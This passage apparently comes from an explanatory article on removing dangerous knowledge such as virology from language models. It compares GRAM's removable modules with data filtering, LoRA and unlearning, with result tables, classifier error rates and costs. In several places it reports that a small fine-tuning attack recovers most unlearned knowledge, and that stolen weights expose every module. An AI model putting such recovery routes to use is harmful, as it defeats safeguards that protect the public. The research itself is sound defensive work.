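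3. After training, keep the modules that a given group of users may have and remove the others.

How well GRAM separates the subjects depends on how often virology text updates the general weights. The separation is cleanest if it never does, but the model then learns both general and hazardous material less well. In the main experiment, about half of the hazardous batches updated the general weights, so the method limits the hazardous knowledge that reaches them but does not exclude it.

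Roland and colleagues measure results by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. In their first experiment, they trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which could be removed. The alternatives included LoRA, which trains small add-ons to a model that has learned only from filtered data, and the maximum-entropy unlearning method by Yuan and colleagues.

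| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the models trained on filtered data scored 0.78 on the topics that had been removed, because knowing general language is enough to predict most of a children's story. GRAM's scores were very close to those of filtering in every column, while a little fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning.

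The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models, 16 billion tokens of general text and code, and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering, and fine-tuning again mostly reversed the unlearning. However, the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, about 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

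Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the GRAM model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. Filtering followed the same trend, and the results are encouraging for both methods. But they caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs. All the results measure prediction loss, so they don't show how the models would do on WMDP. Nobody has yet tested whether training such a model to follow instructions would weaken the separation.

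With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, whereas LoRA got worse at every subject when all its add-ons were active. GRAM's four modules therefore give 16 usable combinations from one training run. GRAM also worked better than LoRA when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

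This is the best argument for GRAM over filtering, but Roland and colleagues hid the labels at random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of documents, such as papers with unusual vocabulary, and the module might then have no similar examples to specialise on. They list such errors among the questions for future research.

### Defining the hazard with a classifier

All these methods need a label for what is hazardous. EleutherAI's team used keywords and a classifier, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, and Roland and colleagues mostly used the database or subject category each document came from. Such labels are broader than a list of facts, because a label for virology covers every fact in every virology document, including facts that nobody has thought of as dangerous. Like RMU, though, these methods are still targeted. None of the biology filters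 would keep out knowledge of chemical weapons, for example, unless it appeared in the same documents.

Broad labels also cover much harmless material. GRAM's cybersecurity category consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, so a model without the cybersecurity module would lose some ordinary computer science. Documents with a harmless label can still contain hazardous passages. Shilov and colleagues labelled each Wikipedia article with only one topic, so the biology in an article on medicine counted as medicine.

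A classifier's threshold determines which of these errors is more common. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a training set contained a million hazardous documents, it would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.2 million harmless ones. A stricter threshold would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

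Better labels would not solve every problem. Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM research, that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Cost, timing and reversibility

Unlearning still takes much less compute for a developer who already has a model. The comparison changes if the developer is about to train one anyway or wants several versions of it.

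| | Unlearning after training | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must choose the hazard | At any time | Before training | Before training |
| Cost of one restricted model | A short fine-tuning run | A full training run, plus the filter | A full training run |
| Cost of five versions | Five short runs | Five full training runs | One full training run |
| Giving trusted users the knowledge | Keep the original model | Train another model | Switch the module on |
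| Recovery by someone with the restricted weights | Usually quick | Slow | Slow in small tests, if the module is gone |

The four modules in the 800-million-parameter experiment increased the number of stored weights by about a quarter, though the model used at most one module at a time during training on labelled data. Roland and colleagues also warn that building GRAM into a production system would take a lot of work, which developers may prefer to avoid.

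The main advantage of unlearning is that a developer can use it within days to remove knowledge of a new kind of hazard discovered after pretraining, whereas a filter or a new module can't be added until the next model is trained. A developer can also combine the methods by filtering out data on hazards known in advance and using later training to suppress the rest. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted attacks better than either did alone.

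Switching a module back on is useful for a company that serves vetted laboratories, but the company must keep the hazardous knowledge on its servers to do so. Someone who stole the complete weights would get every module. A developer who publishes weights can avoid this by deleting the modules first. AE Studio says in its newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called GRAM a promising way to make open models safer.

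Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Filtering seems closer to standard practice. Shilov and colleagues write that leading developers increasingly filter pretraining data, and cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. In August 2025, Anthropic described experiments in removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models' pretraining data, but it doesn't say in its summary of the GRAM research whether any released model uses such a filter.
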